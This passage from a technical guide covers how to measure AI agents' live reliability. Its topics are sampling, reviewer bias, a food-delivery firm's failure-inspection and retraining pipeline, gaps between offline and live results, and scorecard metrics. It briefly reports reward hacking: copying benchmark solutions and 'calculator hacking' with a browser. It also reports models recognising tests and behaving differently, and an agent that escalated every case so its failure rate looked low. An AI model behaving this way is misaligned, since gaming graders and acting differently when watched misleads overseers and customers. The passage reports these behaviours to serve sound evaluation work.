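Here m is the number of runs per customer and ρ is the correlation between results for the same customer. If reviewers read five runs from each of 40 customers and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3. The 200 runs then give only as much information as 67 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from ±2.7 points to ±4.7. Merad and colleagues calculate the uncertainty for such groups from group averages.

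Another remedy is to limit the number of runs from each source. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), a study of instruction files for agents, kept at most two passages per code repository in each stratum because a few large repositories contained many near-identical passages. The shop could limit reviews per customer in the same way, but it would have to adjust the weights. If reviewers read two of a customer's 30 runs, each reviewed run would count as 15.

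Repeat customers also make this week's rate less reliable for predicting next week's. Suppose a single wholesaler accounts for 200 of the week's 400 failures. The 4% estimate is right for this week, but without the wholesaler the rate would be about 2%. The shop must also decide whether to count failed runs or bad customer experiences, since a customer who needs five attempts to get one refund has four failed runs but only one bad experience.

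### Missing and late outcomes

Reviewers can't always find out how a run turned out. A bank may not have confirmed a refund, or a customer may not have returned an item. Kim (2026) points out in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that when a team randomly chooses which runs people review, it knows the chance that any run has a human label. The team can then use weighting to correct for the runs that nobody reviewed. But it doesn't know the chance that a run's outcome will be available, and outcomes may be missing because something went wrong.

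Suppose the outcome is known for 180 of the 200 sampled runs, and 6 of those failed. Ignoring the other 20 gives a failure rate of 3.3%. If all 20 succeeded, the rate in the sample is 3.0%, and if all 20 failed, it is 13%. The team should report this range along with the estimate.

It can narrow the range by following up on some of the missing cases. Say staff pick 10 of the 20 at random, contact the bank or the customer, and find that 3 failed. Each of these 10 runs represents two missing cases, so the estimated number of failures in the sample is 6 + 3 × 2 = 12, or 6%. In this example, the missing cases failed more often than the known ones, and leaving them out would have hidden about half of the estimated failures.

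Recent weeks look better than they were because some failures are discovered late. Suppose the failure rate is 4% every week, but only 60% of failures come to light within seven days. Last week's rate will first appear as 2.4%, while older weeks show the full 4%. The team should therefore compare weekly rates measured after the same number of days. It might publish a provisional rate after seven days and a final one after 60. Dividing 2.4% by 0.6 gives an early estimate of the final rate, but the estimate will be too low if a new kind of fault takes longer to surface.

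### Limits on reading transcripts

Refund conversations contain names, addresses and details of purchases, so a shop may restrict who can read them, delete them after a few weeks or let customers opt out. Each limit can change which runs the sample represents. If many customers in one country opt out, the sample will contain too few runs from that country. Giving the country's remaining runs more weight assumes that the customers who opted out had similar results.

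Deletion caused a problem of this kind in *Who's in Charge?*. Ordinary Claude conversations are stored only for a limited time, so the researchers studied trends over a year using conversations that users had rated, which are kept longer. They warn that rated conversations differ from ordinary use and that the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed during the year. A shop can avoid this by drawing its random sample every week, before the transcripts expire. It can then delete the text and keep each run's verdict, stratum and chance of selection.

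The team can also reduce how much people need to read. A program can compare the card that received the refund with the card that paid, so reviewers don't need to see either number. For broader patterns, *Who's in Charge?* used AI-written summaries of groups of similar conversations, though the researchers noticed during development that the summaries were not always faithful to the transcripts. Some systems don't store conversations by default. Developers who use Google Cloud's agent toolkit, for example, must turn on message recording before its monitors can score the messages.

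### Dividing a fixed number of reviews

Suppose the shop can review 200 runs a week. If it reviews 50 risky runs and 100 others, the margin of error is ±2.7 points, the same as for 200 runs chosen without strata. That leaves 50 reviews for complaints, flagged runs and missing outcomes. Failures found in these last 50 reviews help the team repair the agent, but they must not count toward the estimated rate. The exception is a group that the team defines before the draw and reviews in full, such as every run with a complaint by Monday morning. That group can be its own stratum, in which each run counts once.

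The number of strata should stay small. Merad and colleagues suggest at least 50 human labels per stratum for their standard intervals to be reliable. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which 100 labels were spread over 40 strata, and 30 of the strata got only two labels each. Using half as many score groups gave a more accurate estimate.

If an AI judge scores every run, human reviews are most useful where the judge is least reliable. Kim gives an example with two strata of 500 items. The judge's scores explain 80% of the variation in human ratings in the first stratum and 30% in the second. With 33 human reviews in the first and 61 in the second, the estimate is as precise as one from 200 human reviews without a judge. If the reviews are divided poorly, with 150 in the first and 45 in the second, the same precision takes 195 reviews. Reviewing more where the judge is less reliable has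 a much smaller advantage over reviewing the same share of each stratum, at most about 13% in the cases Kim compared.

Simple strata may provide most of the benefit. In a test on 568 conversations with AI assistants, Merad and colleagues found that 100 human labels combined with an AI judge's verdicts were as useful as 143 to 157 human labels alone. Dividing the conversations by subject, such as finance or programming, worked slightly better than choosing them by the judge's stated confidence. The refund agent's runs might similarly be divided into domestic and cross-border refunds.

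The best division can change when the agent changes. After a new model or a change to the payment tool, last month's failure rates are a poor guide to where failures will occur. For the first few weeks after such a change, the shop should move closer to proportional allocation, which loses little precision if the risk score has stopped working.

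## Reviewing a live run, finding the cause and feeding it back

Once a team has picked a run to review, it has to decide whether the agent failed, what caused the failure and what to change. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan, makes these decisions. Keeta wanted to replace GPT-5.4, the model behind its customer-service agent, with its own smaller model, CARE-31B. The two models served customers side by side, and Keeta used failures in CARE-31B's conversations to guide five rounds of updates between August and October 2026.

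### From a conversation to a verdict

On 1 August, a customer in Saudi Arabia complained that Keeta had taken the money for an order but never confirmed it. The app suggested a delivered order from Merchant B. The customer answered that the order was from Merchant A, but the agent looked up the Merchant B order anyway and reported that it had arrived. The customer corrected it again. The agent acknowledged the mistake, then displayed a card for the same Merchant B order. The customer clicked "confirm", and the agent referred the case to staff without ever checking the right order.

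An inspection begins by saving a fixed copy of the dialogue, the tool calls and results, the state of the order and the policy that applied. A frontier model from outside the company does the screening, analysis and review, so CARE-31B never evaluates its own output. The inspecting model's input leaves out which version produced the conversation and what scores it received earlier, because the model could otherwise copy an old verdict instead of examining the run.

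AI judges are easily swayed by such information, even when they can check the facts themselves. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judges tools for running code and querying databases, then added a false note about an expert's earlier verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly and still failed the run. For one judge, a one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts cut these reversals from 18% to 5%, but notes then corrected only 12% of its wrong verdicts, down from 30%. Brown and colleagues would prefer judges to test an earlier opinion against the evidence, but none of their four remedies achieved this reliably. Leaving the opinion out is simpler, but *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) points out that an old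 score can slip in as a tag on a revised answer.

At Keeta, the screening step gives each conversation a suspicion score and notes where the evidence is. A low rating or a long conversation can raise the score but is never enough to establish a failure. Full analysis takes a lot of resources, so the system admits a limited number of cases from three groups: the most suspicious cases with strong evidence, borderline cases that show where the screening is uncertain, and an exploratory sample of low-scoring or rare cases. Without the exploratory sample, the screener would keep finding only known kinds of failure.

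For each admitted case, the model writes a structured record. It covers what the customer wanted, which procedure the agent followed, what the agent did or promised at the important turns, whether that broke a rule, whether the evidence is sufficient, and the likely cause and repair. Every conclusion must cite specific evidence. In the Merchant A case, the procedure forbids reusing the previous order's result once the customer says it is the wrong order. The record identifies the first lookup of the Merchant B order as the first mistake.

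An independent reviewer, also a model, then challenges the record and can send it back for correction. A case ends in one of four states: confirmed failure, expected behaviour, inconclusive, or failed review, meaning the review itself broke down. The Merchant A case became a confirmed failure after 18.5 minutes. In the other conversation Jiang and colleagues publish, a frustrated customer also saw a card for the wrong merchant. The reviewer rejected the first analysis, then accepted a corrected one, which found the agent had followed the procedure.

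### Why the confirmed-failure rate is a lower bound

Keeta counts an inconclusive case as neither a pass nor a failure because the evidence supports neither. Calling it a pass would teach the screener to treat similar conversations as safe, while calling it a failure would count a gap in the logs as the agent's error. The screener therefore learns only from confirmed failures and cases of expected behaviour.

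The confirmed-failure rate is the number of confirmed failures divided by all the conversations in the frozen set, including those that nobody analysed. Suppose the refund shop uses this process on its 10,000 weekly runs and admits 500. It confirms 200 failures, finds expected behaviour in 240 cases and can't settle the other 60, so the confirmed-failure rate is 2%. If 25 of the unsettled cases and 175 of the 9,500 unadmitted runs were also failures, the true rate would be 4%.

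The true rate is guaranteed to be at least 2% only if all 200 confirmations are correct. The confirmed rate also falls when the screener starts missing more failures, so a decline doesn't prove that the agent has improved. The shop therefore still needs its weekly random sample.

### Finding the cause

Keeta sorts confirmed failures by cause before changing anything.

| Cause | Typical evidence | Repair |
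|---|---|---|
| Model | The model repeats the error with correct instructions and working tools | Train the model on a corrected decision |
| Written procedure or prompt | The instructions are wrong, ambiguous or contradictory | Rewrite them |
| Tool or harness | A tool returns the wrong record, or the harness sends a request to the wrong place | Fix the software |
| Judge | The evidence doesn't support the verdict, or reviewers disagree | Recalibrate the judge and discard the label |
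| Infrastructure | A timeout, a missing file or a failed write | Restore the service and record no verdict on quality |

Training the model on a failure that a tool caused would teach it to work around a broken tool. The Merchant A case could easily lead to this mistake, because the tool that identifies the current order kept returning the Merchant B order, which partly caused the wrong card. When the earliest fault lies in a tool, Keeta sends the case to the tool's owners, even if the model also made mistakes later. Jiang and colleagues don't report how they classified the Merchant A case.

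Keeta replays the conversation where possible, changing one component at a time. If the agent finds the right order once the tool returns correct data, the tool is the likely cause. If the agent still reports on Merchant B, the model or its instructions are the cause. Some cases remain labelled "several causes" or "unknown".

Replay is worthwhile because people often disagree about what caused a failure. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2026) asked computer science graduate students to find the earliest decisive error in failed runs that averaged 156 steps. Two people reviewing the same run blamed the same participant, such as the planner or the agent that booked hotels, 66% of the time. They chose the same step only 40% of the time, and in 38% of pairs the chosen steps were more than 20 steps apart. The best automatic method found the reference step in 24% of runs.

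Reviewers agree much better on whether a run succeeded than on which step was decisive. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of reviewers gave the same verdict on 89–99% of runs by agents that operate a computer, with kappas of 0.77 to 0.88. Zhang and colleagues used different runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports better agreement on the decisive step than they found, with a kappa of 0.67 on long runs with a lot of code, though its reviewers agreed less about the type of error. A team can reasonably act on one careful reviewer's verdict that a refund went to the wrong card. Before a repair that takes a lot of work, it should have a second person name the cause independently, or test the proposed cause by replay.

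### Turning a failure into a repair

When the model is at fault, Keeta cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision. The later turns aren't useful for training because an agent that decided correctly would never have reached them. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, writes the smallest correction that solves the problem, and an independent verifier checks it.

The correction may use only what the agent could have known at that moment. In one example, a tool reported that the courier had not picked up an order, and the agent told the customer that the restaurant was still preparing the food. The correction can remove that unsupported claim, but it can't add an order status that appeared later. It must also follow the policy in force at the time, even if the policy has since changed.

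CARE-31B then attempts the decision again. A frozen copy of the same model, which can see the diagnosis and the correction, rates the possible next words at each point of the attempt. Training moves CARE-31B towards the copy's ratings. The last update used only 280 corrections, after Keeta removed most near-duplicates.

Two more common training methods failed when applied to the same corrections. A model trained to imitate the corrections called tools without stopping. A model trained to prefer them to the original errors handed customers to staff in its first turn. The second model passed only 15.1% of simulated cases, yet its confirmed-failure rate was 1.88%, slightly lower than that of the version Keeta deployed. An agent that hands over every case has few chances to make a mistake, so a low failure rate means little unless the agent also completes its work.

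A company that can't retrain its agent's model can still correct the agent's instructions or output. *AGENT GYM* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google Cloud design in which an expert describes an error in plain language and a model turns the description into a correction rule. A program checks that the rule applies to the failed case, then looks for other cases the rule would affect by accident. The model narrows the rule up to three times to exclude those cases, and an expert must approve it. The paper includes a working invoice system but doesn't measure how much the rules improve it.

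The shop could use the same checks after a refund to the wrong card. A rule that blocks refunds to anyone with two cards would prevent the mistake, but it would also stop many correct refunds. A narrower rule would block only refunds to a card that wasn't used to pay for the order. It has to run before the refund is sent, since correcting the agent's message afterwards wouldn't recover the money.

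### Keeping repairs and tests apart

A team can use a confirmed failure to repair the agent or to create a new test task. If it does both, the answer can leak to the agent, for example when an engineer pastes the failing task into the prompt.

Keeta avoids this by taking training and test cases from different sources. Training cases come from live failures. For the test cases, a program lists the decision points in the current written procedures and builds a simulated case for each. Keeta then freezes the test set, so every candidate version is tested on the same cases. The drawback is that the test includes only situations the procedures cover. An unforeseen failure can lead to a repair, but Keeta never adds it to the test set, so the test doesn't check whether later versions still handle that situation.

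A shop that wants to add live failures to its evaluation set can split them into two pools before anyone starts on a repair. If ten customers report refunds to the wrong card, the shop can randomly assign six customers' cases to the engineers and turn the other four customers' cases into test tasks. It should split the cases by customer, because two runs about the same order are nearly the same case. If there is only one failure, the engineers can use it while a colleague writes an equally difficult task about a different order and in different wording. The original can still join the regression tasks, where a pass shows that the repair works on a known case.

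### Results over five updates

The table shows the first version of CARE-31B, trained on past conversations, and the five updates that followed. Satisfaction is the share of four- or five-star ratings, compared with GPT-5.4's share over the same days.

| Version | Confirmed failures | Simulated cases passed | Satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 6.42% | 93.0% | −4.6 points |
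| Update 1 | 4.35% | 93.1% | −8.0 points |
| Update 2 | 4.72% | 94.6% | −4.9 points |
| Update 3 | 4.47% | 95.3% | −3.1 points |
| Update 4 | 4.11% | 95.2% | +0.3 points |
| Update 5 | 1.97% | 94.1% | +1.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.60% | 96.8% | – |

The first two measures come from a test of 559 simulated cases. A program checked whether the agent had completed each case correctly, and the inspection process then examined the transcripts. The fall from 6.42% to 1.97% is therefore a drop from about 36 simulated failures to 11. GPT-5.4 had about 26, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The 1.97% probably slightly understates the failure rate, because Keeta chose the last update from four training configurations after scoring all four on this test. But each of the four had between 10 and 16 confirmed failures, well below the previous version's 23.

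The other gains are less certain. CARE-31B's pass rate on simulated cases rose from 93.0% to 94.1%, but that is a difference of about six cases, which could easily be chance, and it still trailed GPT-5.4. In satisfaction, CARE-31B went from a statistically significant deficit of 4.6 points to a lead of 1.7 points. That lead has a p-value of 47%, so the ratings support parity but not superiority. Parity is still valuable to Keeta because CARE-31B's median reply time was 27.7% shorter and replacing GPT-5.4 completely would cut the cost per service order by 70.5%.

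The largest doubt is about the inspector, because Jiang and colleagues haven't yet compared its verdicts with human labels, so nobody knows how many failures it misses. They also don't report how accurately it identifies causes. Although the training and test cases are separate, the same inspection process produces both the diagnoses used in training and the verdicts on the test. CARE-31B may therefore have learned to avoid the faults the inspector detects while still making others. A blind human review of random conversations from both models would help show whether this happened.

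### When people do the reviewing

Reviewers in *Counsel* (2026) spent about 20 minutes on each customer-service run, while those in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) spent 8 to 12 minutes checking each industrial agent run for false or unsupported statements. At those speeds, the shop's 200 weekly reviews would take 27 to 67 hours. A team may be tempted to save time by showing reviewers the AI judge's verdict and asking them only to correct it.

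If reviewers see the judge's labels before giving their own, the judge can look much better than it is. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations by theme, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they strongly influenced the labels. GPT-4's F1 score (a combined measure of missed labels and false ones) was 0.47 against unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The participants were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, and experts checking a payment record may well be harder to sway.

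Experts can also be misled when an AI system malfunctions. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify heart sounds with help from an AI system whose accuracy dropped from 90% to 0% in four stages. The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%, and only 12.5% of them mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable.

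Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. This was supposed to protect them, but in the last stage 52% of their final answers were correct, compared with 65% in the group that saw the AI's answer first. Their initial answers had not become significantly worse over the four stages, so the damage occurred when they revised them. This is a good reason for a team checking an AI judge to store the reviewer's first verdict and use it as the label. If the reviewer and the judge disagree, a second person can examine the run without knowing who gave which verdict.

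This protection may matter even more when the judge is more accurate. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched images for targets with the help of boxes drawn by a simulated model. As the boxes became more accurate, people were more likely to accept one that marked the wrong object.

Reviewers also get tired. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people labelling texts in successive batches. Two of them increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, and agreement fell most steeply in the same late batches. Repeated labels are a less useful warning sign for the refund agent, because 96% of its runs are good, so long series of passes are normal. The shop could instead mix a few runs with known faults into each reviewer's queue and end the session when the reviewer starts to miss them.

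## Why offline scores and live results differ

Once reviewers have measured how often an agent fails in live work, the team can compare its live performance with its offline score. The two often differ, and live performance is sometimes better. For example, Keeta's model trailed GPT-5.4 on simulated cases but matched it in customers' ratings.

### A different mix of requests

Suppose a support agent passes 98% of offline refund tasks and 80% of cancellation tasks. If the set is evenly split, the offline score is 89%. If 80% of live requests are refunds, the team should weight each pass rate by its share of live traffic:

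expected live pass rate = 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 80% = 94.4%

If 80% of live requests were cancellations instead, the same agent's expected pass rate would be 83.6%. Reweighting also changes the standard error. With 150 tasks of each kind, it is 1.1 points for the 94.4% figure but 2.6 points for the 83.6% figure, because the latter depends mostly on the less predictable cancellation results. A team with many live cancellations should therefore write more cancellation tasks.

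Reweighting assumes that offline refund tasks are as hard as live refund requests. If the team built its tasks from complaints, the offline ones are probably harder. Reweighting also can't account for types of requests that are missing from the offline set. If 5% of live requests concern gift cards and no task covers them, the live success rate could be anywhere from 89.7% to 94.7%.

### AlphaEval and unclear requests

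*AlphaEval*, published in April 2026, is a benchmark of 94 tasks from seven companies. The researchers spent about a month with each company turning real requirements into tasks, and kept the ambiguity and unstated rules that most benchmarks remove. In one task, the agent chooses six of 24 internship applicants, judging them partly on their passion for technology. A program then compares its choices with the actual interview decisions.

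Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored highest of the 14 combinations of model and agent product tested, with 64.4 out of 100. The same model scored 53.5 in OpenAI's Codex. In Claude Code, its scores ranged from 83.4 on procurement and operations to 35.9 on screening applicants. The overall score weights six fields equally, but few companies divide their work that way. With those scores, a company with 80% procurement and 20% screening would expect an average of about 74, and one with the opposite mix about 45.

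Some of the failures would not show up in tests with clear instructions and a guaranteed solution. When procurement requirements contradicted each other, agents invented a compromise in most responses instead of reporting that no solution existed. Other agents wrote reasonable analyses in a format the company couldn't use.

The paper treats the low scores as evidence of a gap between research benchmarks and production work. That is plausible, but these agents also ran in isolated test environments, and the researchers didn't compare the scores with live results. The score of 64.4 therefore shows that the tasks were hard for early-2026 models, but it doesn't measure how far live performance falls below an offline score.

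### Simulated customers

In most offline tests of support agents, a language model plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with 451 people playing the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

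The simulators were more polite than people, volunteered more details and complained less about mistakes. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of GPT-4o's. The agent's task is easier when a customer opens with a name, email address and order number than when the customer writes "I need to return something" and the agent has to ask questions.

Simulators can also make an agent look worse. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), changing only the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate from 67% to 76%. On 18 selected tasks, the agent succeeded less often with US participants than with simulated customers at one moderate difficulty level (39% against 60%), but more often on the hardest tasks (31% against 0%). The gap on the hardest tasks is probably overstated, because the study used tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated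 runs, and some of those failures may have been bad luck. Each difficulty level also had only three tasks.

The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so testing with a single simulated customer can hide differences between groups.

Better prompting may not make simulators behave more like people. When Zhou and colleagues told a simulator to imitate the human behaviour they had observed, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend testing broadly with simulators, then testing a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people. Those participants are still acting, however, and a customer who is really owed $60 may behave differently.

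### Faults that a test environment lacks

Live tools time out, limit requests and return incomplete or outdated data. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) includes all of these in its fault list. In *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), rejecting 10% of tool calls at random noticeably lowered agents' performance. Much rarer faults still affect many customers. If each call has a 1% chance of failing and a run makes eight calls, 7.7% of runs will have at least one fault. A test environment with perfect tools doesn't show how the agent handles those runs.

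In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) inserted single faults into runs by six models on 24 multi-step tasks. Agents treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time when a tool returned an error, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a plausible wrong value. The 58.8% figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of runs without a fault. Adding an instruction to check every result didn't help.

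The effect on final results was less clear. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, and of the four kinds of fault, only a missing tool clearly lowered that figure, to 39.9%. However, the wrong values in this experiment left the underlying records intact, while a live payment fault might alter them. The shop can add faults from its own logs to some offline trials at roughly the rate they occur.

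### A world that has changed

An offline task reflects the requests and rules that applied when it was written, but these can change, and so can the standards for acceptable work. Several of *AlphaEval*'s partner companies raised their requirements during the project as agents improved, so work that once passed might later have failed.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost when test inputs are old. It used recorded conversations to predict how often new models would misbehave. Predictions based on recent ChatGPT conversations differed from the live rates by a factor of 1.75 on average. With WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the factor was 2.44. Age may not explain the whole difference, since WildChat's users were volunteers who received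 free access.

### Agents that exploit a grader

Exploits such as copying solutions from GitHub, as one model did on SWE-Bench Pro, raise an offline score without helping live customers.

An offline test can reveal an exploit and still badly underestimate how common it will be in live use. In deployment, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" and class it as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted. They found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have exposed the habit before release. But for the later GPT-5.4, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the live rate was 35.2.

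### Models that recognise a test

Models are good at telling tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9–100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from live conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it recognised the tests by obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) provides a standard measure of this ability, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from deployment. Some of its tests come from recent system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models.

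A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. References to being tested appeared in GPT-5.2's reasoning in 1.2–26.8% of runs on alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception, and in 0.018% of live conversations. Reasoning about oversight more generally appeared in 62–76% of alignment-test runs and 0.12% of live conversations. This broader reasoning was also more common in every group of capability tests, which measure whether a model can do a task, than in live conversations.

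These figures make a good result on a recognisable test of honesty or rule-following weaker evidence about live behaviour, though they don't show how many points recognising the test adds to a score. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested.

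Some developers now check for this problem. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentions being tested, both during safety tests and in deployment. The rates were similar except on jailbreak tests, which try to get a model to break its rules. The higher rate on those tests is less worrying because the model sometimes flagged the jailbreak attempt.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between models recognizing a test from the task and recognizing it from the environment. A shop testing its agent can replace "Test Customer" and order 12345 with realistic details, but it can't make an attempted fraud look routine. Using real traffic helps more. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 answer recorded live conversations again, all three measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of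 the live rates.

### Measuring the gap

To compare offline and live results, a team needs to use the same grader for both. Commey recommends running the same automatic checks in the test harness and in production. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 70.6% of the runs that the benchmark's program had marked as failures were successes according to the people playing customers, who also judged 33% of the runs it had passed to be failures or only partial successes. If a shop compares a program's offline verdicts with customers' live ratings, it could mistake a disagreement between graders for a change in performance. Its reviewers should instead grade some offline transcripts by the procedure they use for live runs.

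The next step is to replay recorded live inputs. Williams and colleagues cut conversations off after a user's message, had the new model write the next response and graded it. After release, they applied the same graders to real traffic. When the live rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. In the categories where they could compare methods, replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. But across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

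Replaying an agent's work also requires its tools and data to be in the right state. In *DuMateBench*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 200 tasks from real sessions by restoring the files as they were before the request and removing everything created later. They discarded a task if they couldn't recover an essential file.

When a team can't restore a system, a language model can imitate its tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on programming sessions by OpenAI staff, asking another model to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated runs. With a basic simulator, the model chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original run, the code from that time, past tool results and read-only services.

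Comparing three scores for the same version of an agent helps explain the gap between offline and live results. Suppose the agent passes 94.4% of offline tasks after reweighting, 91% of replayed live requests and 88% of live runs. The 3.4-point drop between the first two scores suggests that live requests are harder than the stored tasks. The further 3-point drop in live runs suggests a difference in the environment, such as tool faults or customers' reactions to the agent's replies. In Williams and colleagues' GPT-5.4 forecasts, the environment mattered most for the largest errors. Without the difference in environment, the worst error would have fallen from a factor of 21 to about 2.5.

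The team should also check over several releases whether offline gains predict live ones. In *AlphaEval*'s survey, 63% of companies had little confidence that model updates improved their products. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) compared five offline benchmarks with 20 live experiments on models that suggest code edits. They did not establish a statistical link between the two, but with at most ten experiments per project phase, they could easily have missed a moderate one. Models that scored higher on one benchmark had more suggestions accepted but also more dismissed, perhaps because the benchmark favoured models that make more suggestions.

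Offline and live comparisons also need the same baseline. In offline tests, the final Copilot model was 82.3% accurate on multi-line code completion, up from 75.9% for the previous model. But in a live test, developers kept 13% fewer suggested characters with the final model alone than with the previous model plus a separate completion model. These results don't contradict each other, because only the live baseline included the second model.

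Results from past experiments can make an offline score more informative. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant at Meta with an offline score meant to predict user engagement. In 113 comparisons from later experiments, the raw score had an F1 of 34.3% and pointed in the wrong direction 31 times. A formula fitted to earlier experiments raised F1 to 81.1% and never pointed in the wrong direction.

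Most of that gain came from comparisons between models in different capability tiers, and the formula took tier into account. Within the same tier, F1 rose only from 63.0% to 66.7%, which could be chance. The formula is therefore unproven for small prompt edits, and engagement is a poor measure of whether an agent handles refunds correctly.

To check whether offline scores predict live results, a team can start by recording how both change with each release. If live results were equally likely to improve or worsen whatever the offline change, the two would move in the same direction in six out of six releases only 1.6% of the time. But teams usually release only versions that did well offline, so these records provide little evidence about whether a low offline score predicts poor live performance. Randomised A/B tests make the live changes easier to interpret.

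### Why offline sets are still useful

An offline test set lets a team give two versions of an agent the same tasks under the same conditions. If simulated customers make both versions look five points better than they are, the difference between the versions is still correct. The test is also safe, because an untested agent can issue a wrong refund without moving any money. Williams and colleagues warn that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms a test is supposed to predict.

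Offline tests can also produce rare cases on demand. If one live run in 10,000 involves a refund split across three cards, the shop sees about one example a week, but it can run 100 offline trials of that case in an afternoon. Replay doesn't remove this advantage, because it can miss rare failures just as spot review can.

An offline test set can be useful even if it poorly predicts overall live results. Gong and colleagues kept 19 test cases for known faults, such as duplicated code. Scores on these cases had almost no correlation with how many suggestions developers accepted, but the team found the cases useful for screening out models with those faults. Similarly, if a new version sends a refund to the wrong card in an offline test, that is a good reason to hold it back, even if its average score has improved.

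## What an agent's scorecard records and how to test it

By this stage, a team has several figures for the same agent, from different weeks, samples and graders. The scorecard should give enough detail about each figure for a reader to judge how far to trust it.

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the system's operating conditions, and evidence from the exact configuration in use. They also point out that calculating an incident rate requires a record of how much work the system did. Forty refunds to the wrong card would be 4% of 1,000 runs but 0.04% of 100,000.

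A scorecard for the refund agent might look like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Agent 4.2: model dated 12 May, prompt 31, payment tool 2.0, refund policy of 1 June |
| Dates | Runs from 8–14 June; outcomes as known on 21 June |
| Task mix | 60% damaged goods, 30% late returns, 10% refunds split between cards |
| Offline success | 90% of 300 tasks (87–93%), evaluation set 2.0 |
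| Live success | 96% of 200 randomly chosen runs (92–98%) |
| Consistency | 0.82 over five trials of each offline task |
| Robustness | 0.96 with reworded requests; 0.93 with tool faults |
| Confidence quality | Calibration error 6 points; discrimination 0.71 |
| Rule violations | In 10,000 runs checked by program: 0 high severity, 3 medium, 41 low |
| Cost | $0.30 per run; 12% of cases handed to staff |
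| Not measured | Politeness, because the judges disagreed too often |

The second date matters because some failures are discovered late. The zero for high-severity violations covers only the rules that a program can check. Even for those rules, the true violation rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three.

The cost field should include the cost of work that the agent passes on. Suppose one version costs $0.30 a case and hands 12% of cases to staff, who cost $5 a case, while another costs $0.40 and hands over 6%. With staff costs included, the first version costs $0.90 a case and the second $0.70.

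### Formulas for consistency, robustness and safety

Success and cost are easy to define, but the scorecard fields between them need formulas. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Princeton University, proposes twelve metrics. They cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four ideas borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

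Outcome consistency measures whether repeated trials of a task end the same way:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of trials that the agent passes on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent passes all five trials or fails all five, 0.36 if it passes four, and 0.04 if it passes three. An agent that always fails therefore counts as perfectly consistent, whereas pass^k rewards only repeated success. This is deliberate, since the scorecard already has a field for success.

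The score depends on the number of trials. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each task should score 0, but with five trials it averages 0.2, because five results can't split evenly and often split quite unevenly. With 20 trials it averages 0.05. Two scorecards are comparable on this field only if they use the same number of trials. Storing the result of every trial also helps, because a team can then recalculate its old scores if the formula is corrected. An earlier version of the Princeton paper stated this formula incorrectly until readers noticed.

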